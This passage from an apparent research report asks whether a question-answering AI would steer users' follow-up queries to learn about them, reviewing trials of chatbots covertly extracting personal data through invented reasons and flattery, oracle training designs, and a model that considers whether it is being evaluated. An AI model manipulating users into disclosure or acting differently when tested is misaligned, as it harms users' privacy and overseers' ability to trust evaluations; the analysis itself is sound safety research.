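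A cost just below the threshold provides almost no protection. At c = 0.14, the police can expect to gain at most 0.02, but that is enough to justify watching, and given enough time they almost certainly find the stash. The dealer then loses everything, even though the police gain very little. Mardziel and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the model, which treats the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. For the same reason, users could still lose much of their privacy even if a calculation showed that a solver gains little by steering.

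The police can also save money by staying at home, but a solver has to read its users' queries anyway. Deterring steering can therefore reduce only what the solver learns by steering. The solver still learns, without extra effort, whatever the queries reveal after neutral answers.

#### When frequent change reveals more

In the last experiment, a secret that changes more often is less safe. There are five buildings, each with 24 floors, and 24 gangs. Each gang has one floor, the same in every building, and moves its stash between the buildings in its own fixed order. The police know every gang's floor and order, but not which gang they are watching. Half the time, the police learn from a stakeout which building the stash is in, and otherwise they learn nothing. A stakeout never reveals the floor.

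If the stash stayed where it was, the police could identify the building but would have only a 1/24 chance of choosing the right floor, however long they watched. Each move shows them part of the gang's order. Once they know the order, they can identify the gang and therefore the floor. Mardziel and colleagues calculate that, if every stakeout worked, the police would need four observations when the stash moves at every step and 20 when it moves at every fifth step.

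People who use a chatbot for work could similarly reveal their job through the questions they ask over time. If someone asks about payroll at the end of each month, stock counts each quarter and tax returns every January, the pattern suggests a bookkeeper at a small firm, even if no single question would. Someone whose questions never changed would reveal less. If they only asked about spreadsheets, for example, they could have any of hundreds of different jobs.

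Mardziel and colleagues suspect that this happens only if the secret is closely related to the rule for how it changes, as the floor is to the gang's route. If the gangs chose their next building at random, their moves would reveal nothing about the floor. A user's moods may well change in a way that is closer to random, while the topics someone asks about at work probably follow the demands of the job.

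## Experiments on chatbots that get people to reveal more

Researchers have run quite a few experiments in which a chatbot gets people to reveal things about themselves, but most are of little use for understanding a solver. In the largest, the chatbot just asks for personal information. In others, it also adjusts its approach to earlier replies. A solver answers questions instead of asking them, so the most relevant experiments are the few in which different answers lead users to ask different things next. None of these measured in bits how much the later queries revealed.

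### Chatbots that ask

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. Each person chatted about a topic of their choice with one of 12 chatbots, which were three open models each prompted in four ways. The benign version had no special instructions. The direct version openly asked for personal details at every turn. A third version dealt with the user's request before asking for personal details. The reciprocal version did the same, but also offered sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people. Participants learned the purpose of the study only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

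Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories ranging from names to credit card numbers. The benign chatbots collected almost none, and the reciprocal ones collected more. The direct and help-first chatbots collected the most, in similar amounts. More than 90% of the people whose chatbot asked for personal information gave it some. When the researchers instead used an optional form before the chat, only 24% did.

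These counts include false information, and people lied more to the chatbots that asked bluntly. The researchers compared what a sample of participants had told the chatbots with the recruitment platform's records. They confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or help-first chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. Other people gave vague answers, such as an age range or only a continent.

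People considered the direct and help-first chatbots riskier for their privacy than the reciprocal and benign ones. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones and found their questions about as relevant, but revealed significantly more to the reciprocal ones. Users who rely on a chatbot feeling intrusive to warn them would probably get no warning from a reciprocal one.

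Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters collected the most information, followed by the 8-billion version. Mistral with 7 billion collected the least, apparently because it tended to stop asking questions after the first two or three rounds. The larger Llama often asked several questions at once, and people felt that it asked for too much information, but they did not rate it as riskier. All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably follow such instructions more consistently.

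The trial shows what a chatbot can collect when it may ask for anything. A solver is more limited, because it would look very odd if it explained a chemical reaction and then asked for the user's age. The benign chatbots may have learned more than the result shows, because the software counted only what people stated. A chatbot can also learn from how people write, as the system in *ProfiLLM* did when it estimated people's expertise from their wording alone.

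### Chatbots that adapt their approach

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing an adaptive strategy with fixed ones. In the study, 84 people, mostly Chinese university students, each had nine conversations about study, work or daily life. In the targeted version of the experiment, the chatbot helped with the user's task while covertly trying to obtain one particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details.

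The chatbots used four approaches. They could lead gently from a harmless topic to a personal one, say something false about the user and wait for a correction, mention what other people do, or invent a reason for needing the information. Four chatbots each kept to one approach, and a fifth picked one at random at every turn. The adaptive chatbot first estimated how willing the user was to share information and how precisely they could do so, then picked an approach to match. A baseline chatbot had the same hidden aim but used none of the four approaches.

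| Chatbot | Conversations in which it got the targeted information |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7% |
| False statements to correct | 46.2% |
| Gentle change of topic | 49.5% |
| What other people do | 53.5% |
| Random approach each turn | 56.8% |
| Invented reason | 63.3% |
| Adaptive | 73.3% |

The adaptive chatbot beat the random one by 16.5 points and the best single approach by 10. The random chatbot did worse than the one that always invented a reason, so variety alone doesn't explain the adaptive chatbot's lead.

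The 10-point lead is weak evidence, though. If the participants were spread evenly over seven chatbots and two versions of the experiment, each group had only six people and 54 conversations. The differences among all seven chatbots are too large to be chance, but a 10-point difference between two of them could easily be. The adaptive chatbot also obtained only slightly more targeted items per conversation than the best single approaches (1.02 against 0.96).

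Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It also gives the baseline success rate as 20.2%, and its headline increase of 205% depends on that lower figure. The chatbot that mentioned what other people do reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but obtained an average of only 0.31 targeted items per conversation. These two figures can't both be true of the same conversations, because every success requires at least one item.

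The bigger problem for this report is that the "fixed" chatbots still adapted what they said, because a language model wrote each reply after reading the conversation. Only their general approach stayed the same. The experiment therefore measures what a chatbot gains by also adapting its approach, which could be much less than the full adaptivity gap.

Without much effort, the baseline chatbot obtained some personal information in about half of its conversations. When the other chatbots were seeking something else, such as financial details, people still mentioned their habits and lifestyle at least three-quarters of the time.

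The participants did not seem to mind, rating the adaptive chatbot about as highly as the baseline for usability, trust and satisfaction. Many thought its questions were necessary for good advice. People can also miss this kind of steering. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants readily noticed intrusive requests and obvious bias, but often missed flattery and other tactics that resembled normal chatbot behaviour. Users would probably miss more in a real conversation, where they have no neutral reply for comparison.

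In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people each had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every conversation began with a set question, such as where the person would like to travel. The model then chose its own follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. Another model read all the transcripts and estimated five personality traits.

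The chatbot's estimates correlated with the results of a standard 50-item personality questionnaire, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are uncertain because the study had so few participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the chatbot's profile of them as highly as the questionnaire's, at around 4 out of 5.

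Matšenas and colleagues suggest that the follow-ups helped, because earlier studies that applied language models to existing texts mostly found lower correlations. But those studies used different people, models and texts. To measure what the follow-ups added, the researchers would have needed another group to answer the same 20 questions without them.

### Language models playing twenty questions

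In a guessing game, researchers know every possible secret, so they can calculate how much each question reveals. They usually score a question by its expected information gain, which is the leakage a greedy attacker expects from the next step. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes a way to apply this score to people. The method trains a language model on many series of questions and answers, treats the model's uncertainty about a person's future answers as uncertainty about the person, and picks the question that should reduce that uncertainty most.

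Current models are fairly good at such games. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), six models tried to identify the subject of an article by asking yes-or-no questions. They were allowed only as many questions as they would need if each one split the remaining candidates in half. Two of the models opened with questions that applied to only about a fifth of the candidates, which yields about 0.72 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Some models gained a full bit per question by asking how the subject's name was spelled, which makes it easy to divide a list exactly in half.

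That trick would be hard to use on people. *Game of Thought* (2026) also found that models told to split the candidates evenly would ask whether a name began with a letter from A to M. It instructed the models to avoid such questions because real respondents might struggle to answer them. A solver has to deal with what the user asked, so it can seldom divide its users into equal halves either.

Planning ahead seems to help a little. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a simulated animal-guessing game with GPT-5. Choosing the question with the best immediate gain left about 28.0 candidates after two questions and 20.3 after three. Looking two or three questions ahead left 25.8 and 18.0, a difference of between 0.1 and 0.2 bits.

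These studies mostly compare adaptive methods with each other. Even the simplest method in *Game of Thought*, for example, asks a language model for the next question. *Forty Questions* (2026) tests fixed lists, although the secret is which language model gave the answers. With five questions, a list chosen in advance to be informative scored 62.0%, while random lists averaged 38.8%. With ten, the scores were 81.1% and 67.5%. When an adaptive method beats random questions, much of its lead may therefore come from better questions rather than from adapting, as with the attack on the AES chip.

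The games also limit replies in a way that conversations do not. *Re-Search* (2026) uses the chain rule to prove that T questions can reveal at most

T × log₂ |A| bits

where |A| is the number of possible replies. This holds for adaptive questions and noisy replies. Twenty yes-or-no questions can therefore reveal at most 20 bits. But a single ten-word query, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could in principle carry 133. The limit is far too high to reassure a chatbot user, though most of that capacity has nothing to do with the person's secrets.

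### Answers that change the next question

Suggested follow-up questions are probably the simplest way for a chatbot to influence what people ask next. How often people use them varies widely. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan. Over 107 days, 20 workers sent it 1,761 messages, 1,040 of which (59%) were suggested questions they had tapped. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) reports on 96 people who used a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp. When suggestions were available, users chose one as their next action only 4.3% of the time.

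The effort required may explain much of this difference. WaLLM's users had to request suggestions and wait for them, while the health workers could open theirs directly from each answer, and some of the health workers found typing in Hindi difficult. WaLLM's users also made 89% of their selections from the first two suggestions, the only ones shown unless they asked for more.

Companies have tested suggestions on a much larger scale. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, tuned the suggestions in Alibaba's Qwen app, which proposes further changes after it edits a picture. In a 14-day randomised test with millions of users, the new suggestions raised the click rate by 32.7% and turns per user by 39.9%, compared with the old ones. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) reports a rise in clicks of up to 34% for a chatbot called Cici. Both papers give only relative increases, so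 it isn't clear what share of users took a suggestion.

These tests show that changing the suggestions can affect what people do next and how long they stay, but not that the company learned more about users from each click. Training on clicks favours suggestions that most people like, so a click may reveal little about the person who clicked.

The Qwen app normally writes six suggestions and displays three of them at random, so its logs already contain a kind of randomised experiment. Someone with those logs and reliable facts about the users could estimate how much each choice reveals.

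Other experiments examine what people type for themselves. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), 115 people researched a controversial topic using either web search or a chatbot that drew on the same articles. For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that supported their existing opinion and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The average was 1.5% with web search and 15–16% with the chatbot. One-sided queries can reveal what someone thinks, so opinions would probably have been easier to infer from the chatbot queries than from the web searches.

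Some of this difference may come from the medium rather than the answers. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT to learn about a subject with people who used Google. Participants described starting with a narrow query in 32 of 98 entries about ChatGPT but only 5 of 140 about Google, often because they wanted something relevant to their own situation. The chatbot's answers can't explain these opening queries, which come before any answer.

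A second experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* varied the chatbot's opinions. When the chatbot agreed with the user, the user's queries became even more one-sided. This is good evidence that answers can change later queries in a way that depends on the person. It is weaker evidence of learning, because the researchers had to know each user's opinion in advance to make the chatbot agree with it.

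*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 146 people to use a chatbot with or without prompts beside its answers. The prompts encouraged people to check sources, ask follow-ups or consider other perspectives. When the topic was whether students should listen to music during exams, people with the prompts sent an average of 9.25 queries, compared with 5.95 for people without them, and their queries covered a wider range. When the topic was whether to ban social media for under-16s, the prompts made almost no difference to the number of queries. The study did not measure what the queries revealed about the people who sent them.

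In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were more likely to write a follow-up when they disagreed with the AI's answer, so a solver could learn something about what a user believes from whether they write one. But people also stop for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a site for comparing chatbots and found that slower first answers made a second question less likely, by about two percentage points for each unit of slowness on a logarithmic scale.

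Kaneko and colleagues' study of support assistants still comes closest to testing the central question, because it counted the personal facts in users' messages after different answers, but its users were simulated.

### Why disclosed items are not bits

Most of these studies count disclosed items, and an item can be worth almost any number of bits. Suppose a chatbot learns whether someone has a yes-or-no trait that 10% of people have, such as being left-handed. On average, this is worth:

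−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

A "yes" is worth about 3.3 bits, because it is surprising, but nine times in ten the answer is "no", which is worth only 0.15. If the chatbot instead learns someone's birthday, and all 365 days are equally likely, it gains:

log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits

Each of these counts as one item, but it would take 18 independent traits of the first kind to give as much information as one birthday. The probability of guessing correctly rises from 0.9 to 1 for the trait and from 1/365 to 1 for the birthday. Neither measure reflects how sensitive the information is. Learning whether someone has a rare medical condition gives less than half a bit on average, yet many people would much rather reveal their birthday.

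Items also overlap. If someone has said they live in Lyon, the fact that they live in France counts as another item but adds no bits of information.

False answers also reduce the information gained, much more for some items than for others. Suppose three people in ten lie, giving a random wrong date or the opposite of the true yes-or-no answer. The birthday still provides about 5.1 bits, but the trait provides only 0.04. Since the direct chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial received more false information, their lead over the reciprocal ones could be smaller in bits than in items, or could disappear.

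The adaptive chatbot in *Power of Words* succeeded in 73.3% of conversations, and the best single approach succeeded in 63.3%. How much more information the adaptive chatbot would gain depends on the secret. If the secret were a birthday, everyone who disclosed it told the truth, and a refusal revealed nothing, those rates would correspond to 6.2 and 5.4 bits, a gap of about 0.85 bits. For the trait that 10% of people have, the gap would be 0.05 bits.

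The personality study is easier to convert, because it reports correlations. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, their mutual information is:

−½ log₂ (1 − r²)

This gives 0.11 bits for agreeableness and 0.30 for extraversion. If the five traits were independent, the total would be about 0.9 bits. That is surprisingly little for 20 conversations, but it counts only the information the estimates give about the questionnaire scores. The transcripts presumably also contain a lot about the participants' jobs, friends and travel plans.

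### The missing experiment

No study has given neutral, fixed and adaptive answers to people from the same population and compared what their next queries revealed. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much a real solver would gain from influencing people's queries and how much from adapting its answers.

The experiment would need real people with the same kind of problem, such as a slow laptop, who each have a secret that the researchers can verify but the chatbot doesn't know. The researchers might ask participants about their work and backups a week before the conversation and withhold the replies from the chatbot. The secret should also be something the chatbot's answers can't change during the conversation.

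Every chatbot would answer the user's questions properly, but they could differ in an extra remark at the end of each answer. The neutral chatbot would add remarks unrelated to the secret. The fixed one would give every user the same remarks in the same order, and the adaptive one would choose from those same remarks after reading each query. A fourth group of users could receive remarks from experts with no interest in the secret, to show what an honest answerer would learn.

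The researchers would have to use a pilot study to find the best fixed list. They would also have to keep the speed and length of the answers similar across groups. The analysis would have to include people who left early, since a remark might cause people to leave.

To measure leakage, the researchers could train a model to predict the secret from the conversation, including the chatbot's answers, and test it on people it had not seen. If p(x) is the share of people with the secret value x, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x after reading the conversation, then:

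leakage ≈ average of log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

where x is each person's true value. For example, if the model raises the probability of a trait from 0.1 to 0.4, it scores 2 bits for someone who has the trait and −0.58 for someone who doesn't. A poor model gives too low an estimate, so every group needs an equally good one. The researchers should also report how often the model's best guess is right, and calculate both figures after each turn. After the opening query, which comes before any remark, the groups should score about the same.

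Measuring the adaptivity gap would take many more people than measuring the gain from influence. In the invented example of the slow laptop, two exchanges gave a gain from influence of 0.740 bits and an adaptivity gap of 0.212 bits. Even with a perfect prediction model, an experiment would need about 23 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, and about 600 per group to have the same chance of detecting the gap. An experiment with six people per group would probably miss both.

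## Whether a question-answering AI would steer its users' questions

In the slow-laptop example, the most a solver can learn in two exchanges is 1.009 bits. A real solver would get close to that only by luck, or because something pushed its answers in that direction. An argument that something will push them needs four premises:

1. Something selects among the acceptable answers to a question.
2. The selection depends on what the user asks afterwards.
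3. An answer does better in the selection if it leads to revealing or predictable queries.
4. The solver, or the process that trains it, can tell which answers do this.

### Choosing between acceptable answers

When a question has several acceptable answers, training makes some of them more likely than others, and companies compare versions of a model and keep the one they prefer. Some systems even choose what to suggest as the user's next query. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) does this for online shopping with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One of its prompts calls for three follow-ups that the user could click. If the user's aim is clear but broad, the follow-ups should narrow it to specific details. The fine answers in the laptop example do roughly the same.

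Selection doesn't have to favour revealing answers, though. Suppose a solver tosses a coin to decide whether to open with the neutral answer or the coarse one, then gives the fine answer that the follow-up points to. It gains 0.348 bits with the neutral opening and 1.009 with the coarse one, or about 0.68 on average. It gains the remaining 0.33 bits only if something favours the coarse opening, which could simply be that users find it more helpful.

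### Whether later queries affect the score

In episodic training, each answer gets its own score, and the user's later questions can't change it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They worry that an oracle would manipulate people into releasing it, but the same designs could also remove a motive to get people to reveal more about themselves.

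Their counterfactual oracle shuts down after every answer. Usually people then read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally there is an "erasure", which means that nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system instead waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. The reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest average score to an answer equal to the expected value of F. The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't earn more by influencing readers.

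Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if people see a prediction of 6. A network that learned from the public cases could settle on 10.5 for this company, because publishing that prediction produces a profit of 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned only from cases where its prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones.

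This design suits few of the questions people ask a solver. An automatic system can't check an explanation of ransomware, and it can judge a prediction about a medical treatment only if someone really tries the treatment after an erasure. But developers could get much of the benefit by having someone other than the user rate each answer separately, without seeing what the user asked next.

The other design, a low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a list of safe answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke say its reward must also be episodic, because a series of answers can be dangerous even if each one is safe. The same is true of steering, since a remark about work laptops looks innocent until one reads the remarks before it.

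Several recent training methods let later messages affect the score. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), the reward comes at the end and measures the quality of the whole conversation, so an early answer gets credit for what it leads to. The reward shrinks as the conversation gets longer, to stop the agent from asking clarifying questions indefinitely. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) calculates a reward from the user's next message, raising it for words like "thanks" and lowering it for words like "redo", and uses the reward to update a record of that user's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists continuing the conversation and returning the next day among possible signals, though its experiments use heart emojis. So the second premise is true of some systems and false of others,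 depending largely on how developers choose to train them.

### What training leaves open

Episodic scoring doesn't guarantee that the resulting system ignores later questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical data, where its predictions could not have affected anything. Many different policies fit such data equally well, and they come apart only when people start to act on the answers. Rubi and Johannes describe three ways in which the policies can differ:

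| Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual: predicts a world that its answer doesn't affect | Factual: predicts the real world, including the effects of its answer |
| Myopic: considers only the current question | Non-myopic: also considers the effect on other questions |
| Causal: considers only what its own answer brings about | Acausal: also considers what its answer implies about the answers of similar systems |

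Whether an oracle would steer its users' questions depends mostly on whether it is myopic, meaning that it optimises only its current answer. A non-myopic oracle that maximised its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would benefit from people asking nothing. Both would look perfect in training. The first might learn a lot about its users by keeping them talking, while the second would learn very little.

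A counterfactual oracle could still distort its predictions about the hypothetical world to get better questions in the real one. Even a myopic oracle might steer questions if it were acausal, making later ones easier on the assumption that its copies would do the same for it. Rubi and Johannes think that training may well produce myopic oracles by default, but that no current method can guarantee or check this.

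A similar disagreement came up in 2019, in the comments on a contest for good questions to ask an oracle. Wei Dai discussed a sequence of oracles, each aiming to perform well on a fixed distribution of inputs. Dai argued that manipulation would change which inputs arrive but wouldn't improve performance on any given input. Paul Christiano questioned this, asking whether the answer to the first question affects both the second question and its answer.

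Dai replied that each question was meant to include the relevant history. A first answer that helped with the second question would therefore already be part of that question, and wouldn't make it any easier than it always was. Dai then conceded that this assumption wasn't safe, because an oracle that escaped could give the next oracle a false history.

Dai's argument seems right for a solver that developers score on a fixed set of questions. It fails if they average the score over whatever questions arrive, because a solver can then improve its average by attracting easier ones, just as a student can raise their marks by choosing easier courses.

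Christiano also objected to reasoning about what a reward-seeking oracle would do, because showing that manipulation earns no extra reward doesn't show that training will produce a model that never manipulates. Christiano preferred to ask which model a given training method would select, and by default assumed that it selects the one that best predicts the data already collected, not the one that would do best by changing what happens next.

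In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger suggested subtracting other questions' losses from an oracle's loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. This would remove a motive for oracles to help each other. He then pointed out that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the current answer, so it wouldn't affect gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network. A change to the reward can therefore change the incentives in theory without changing the model that training produces.

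Christiano's argument is reassuring about models that learn only from old data, but less so if that data includes users' reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on a fixed collection of real conversations, including people's feedback on earlier answers. A model could learn from these conversations which answers tend to get a welcome follow-up. According to the paper, continually updating a deployed model on its own conversations should bring major gains. The model's answers would then also shape its future training data.

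### Systems that change their own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training teaches a learner to use such opportunities when developers don't intend it to. In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. The training rule counts only the current reward, so the learner should defect. If it cooperates, training has taught it to give up reward now to improve its future situation.

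Ordinary training almost always produced defectors. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that had recently cooperated was in a better position at the next comparison, so the process was more likely to copy it. Each learner's policy was a single number, so none of them could have planned this.

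An outer loop of this kind isn't always necessary. A standard algorithm called Q-learning, also set to count only the current reward, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also tried "context swapping", which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the later benefits of each learner's actions go to another learner. This mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made users' interests drift further, though only once the recommender was more than 60% accurate.

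A company runs an outer loop by hand if it trains several versions of a solver episodically, compares a month of user statistics and releases the winner. This loop would be weak, because a few comparisons a year select far less strongly than an automated process. Krueger and colleagues found more failures with larger populations and more frequent comparisons, so the risk should grow if companies automate these decisions.

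### Whether revealing queries score better

The third premise treats revealing and predictable queries alike, but they pull in opposite directions. Suppose developers scored a solver on how well it predicted its users' queries. Adding up the turns as in the earlier formulas, and leaving out the opening query, the average surprise over a conversation is:

total surprise = leakage + chance

Every bit that the queries reveal about the user would count against the solver as much as a bit of random noise. Learning about the user early so that later queries are easier to predict wouldn't help, because the total already includes those queries. The solver would do best by getting everyone to type "yes", as in the earlier example.

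Selection for success can also favour less revealing queries. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. Each has 100 users, who begin with a routine request. Users who get an excellent draft next ask for help with something more sensitive, such as raising a concern about their team's direction, while those who get a merely usable draft make another routine request. The better model writes excellent drafts more often, so 80 of its users make a sensitive request, compared with 10 for the other model. Sensitive emails are harder to write, so the better model's overall success rate is lower, at about 81% against 87%. A company that compared the models on live users might keep the worse one, and would then learn less about its users.

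The case for the premise is stronger if knowing the user helps the solver give better answers. Suppose the person with the slow laptop is satisfied only if the final advice fits both the kind of laptop and whether they have backups. The solver's best guess about both is right 30% of the time after two neutral answers and 81% after the two most revealing ones. If satisfaction at the end is worth one point, the revealing answers gain about half a point, so training might favor them even if the opening answer is slightly worse. With episodic scoring, the opening answer would have to be the better one in its own right.

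Some researchers reward this directly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, give a chatbot a bonus at each turn for improving its model of the user:

reward = ordinary reward + γφ(b′) − φ(b)

Here b and b′ are the chatbot's beliefs about the user before and after the user's reply, φ measures how good those beliefs are, and γ is a discount factor. If φ were minus the entropy and γ were 1, the average bonus would equal the leakage for that turn. For φ, Wan and colleagues use measures of how accurately the chatbot predicts the type of user. They trained one chatbot to teach simulated students with different learning styles and another to recommend exercise to simulated people of different ages, personalities and states of health. With the bonus, the chatbots drew out more information and adapted to it better than with ordinary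 training.

Because these chatbots could ask questions directly, the experiment provides little evidence about how well a solver could steer users through its answers. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change which strategy is best. If that theorem applies here, the ordinary reward already favoured learning about the user, and the bonus only helped training find that strategy, so stronger training might find it without a bonus. The theorem may not hold for short conversations, where the bonuses can add up to a real reward for information unless something cancels them at the end.

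### Whether a solver could know what works

Unlike Boreale and Pampaloni's attacker, a solver that had learned only mathematics and chemistry wouldn't know how people respond to its answers, so at first it couldn't plan which answers would steer their next questions. It might not need to plan, since the learners in the prisoner's dilemma didn't, but their training process could measure the results of their actions, which isn't possible for a solver whose training process never sees later queries.

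The solver could also learn what it is missing from its conversations. Suppose it remembers them and gives each laptop user the same answer twice. The user's two follow-ups agree 82% of the time with the coarse answer and 52% with the neutral answer, compared with 50% by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, the solver would need about 17 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the pattern with the coarse answer, and about 4,900 with the neutral answer. It could therefore find out that the coarse answer sorts people into two groups before it knew what the groups were. This assumes, as the example does, that people respond to each answer independently, because their follow-ups would also agree if they just repeated themselves.

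Christiano doubts that developers can rely on keeping knowledge about people from an AI. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers whether an AI that knew little about people would answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a human would say. Christiano expects some information to leak anyway, because anything people make reveals something about how they think. An AI may also learn enough from being trained to answer questions to work out how humans see the world. Christiano compares the approach to "security through obscurity", since it depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. Hiding those facts would still defeat some specific arguments that honest answers are hard to obtain, so Christiano might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

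A comment below that post raises a further problem with training an AI so that an adversary can't extract the hidden facts from its internal states. The test works only if the adversary doesn't already know those facts. This condition is hard to meet for facts about humans in general, because nobody can repeat the training in a world where humans are different. It should be easier to meet for facts about individual users, who differ from one another.

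Current general-purpose models already infer a lot from prompts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one test, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

This suggests that the model reasons about who might have written a prompt and why, as a steering solver would need to. It doesn't tell us how accurate that reasoning is. If the model considered the same question in 96% of ordinary conversations, its doing so would give no information about whether it was in a test. If it considered the question in only 10% of them, and tests and ordinary conversations were equally common, whether it did so would give about 0.64 bits on average. Recognising a test is also different from working out one person's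 job or opinions, and the result may not apply to a solver that has seen little human data, because Mythos has seen a lot.

The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model behaved differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate measure from Anthropic, the model's developer. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a solver did behave differently in tests, an experiment could find no steering even though the solver steers users in ordinary use.

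### Steering by accident

A solver can draw out revealing queries even if nothing selects for them. In Li's example, the better email model gets eight times as many sensitive requests because people trust it after a good first draft. In the ransomware conversation, the user asked about dental practices because the chatbot had correctly mentioned medical records. Neither answer had to be chosen for what it would lead the user to reveal, so users can say more than they would have after a vaguer answer even if the second, third and fourth premises are all false.

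Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prevent the behaviour from happening incidentally. Episodic training could therefore remove a reason to steer without reducing what an honest answerer learns.

Researchers could try to separate the two kinds of steering by training two copies of a solver. Both would get scores for the quality of each answer. One would also get credit for its own users' later messages, while the other would get credit for messages from randomly chosen conversations, which its answers couldn't have affected. If the first copy learned more about its users, the difference would be due to selection. Anything the second copy learned would be accidental or come from habits both copies had before the experiment.

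Accidental leakage matters more if someone keeps the conversations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available only to people who let the company retain their data for 30 days. The leakage formulas measure what an ideal reader could infer from a conversation, and the model taking part may notice only some of that. Even if nobody trains on the transcript, a stronger model could later extract more from it without having influenced any of the questions.

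## What fixed question lists, batches and menus do to the leakage

Developers can remove a solver's reasons to steer, but its answers may still lead users to ask revealing questions. Users can also restrict the conversation, which helps whether or not the solver has reasons to steer. Some restrictions stop answers from affecting later questions. Others limit how much each question can reveal, or how much of the conversation the solver can see.

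### Writing the questions in advance

If someone writes all their questions before reading any answers, the answers can't influence the questions, so the gain from influence and the adaptivity gap are both zero. The solver learns only what the list reveals.

Even before the assistant replies, users can reveal a lot. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, they stated a personal fact in about a fifth of their opening messages.

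Rakotonirina and Köpf prove in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* that an attacker who can only compare a program's running times for different inputs learns nothing if the inputs don't affect the running time. An attacker who knows the absolute times might still learn something, such as how many 1s the key contains. A solver with a fixed list is like the second attacker because it can read the questions, even though it can't compare people's reactions to different answers.

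A list can leak more than a conversation. Suppose each answer could go one of two ways, and the user's next question depends on which. In a conversation, the user asks three questions. A list that is sure to include those three needs seven: one opening question, two possible second questions and four possible third ones. The solver sees all seven, including four the user would never have asked. An attacker with a fixed plan also has to include questions for every possible answer.

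Users also can't list questions they don't know to ask. The person at the dental practice asked about the reporting deadline only because the chatbot had mentioned the duty to report. Someone with only one chance to write might describe their whole situation in case it mattered, and so reveal their workplace immediately.

### Asking in batches

Users can keep some of the benefit of follow-ups by asking several questions at once, reading all the answers, and then sending another batch. The answers can influence questions in the next batch but not in the same one.

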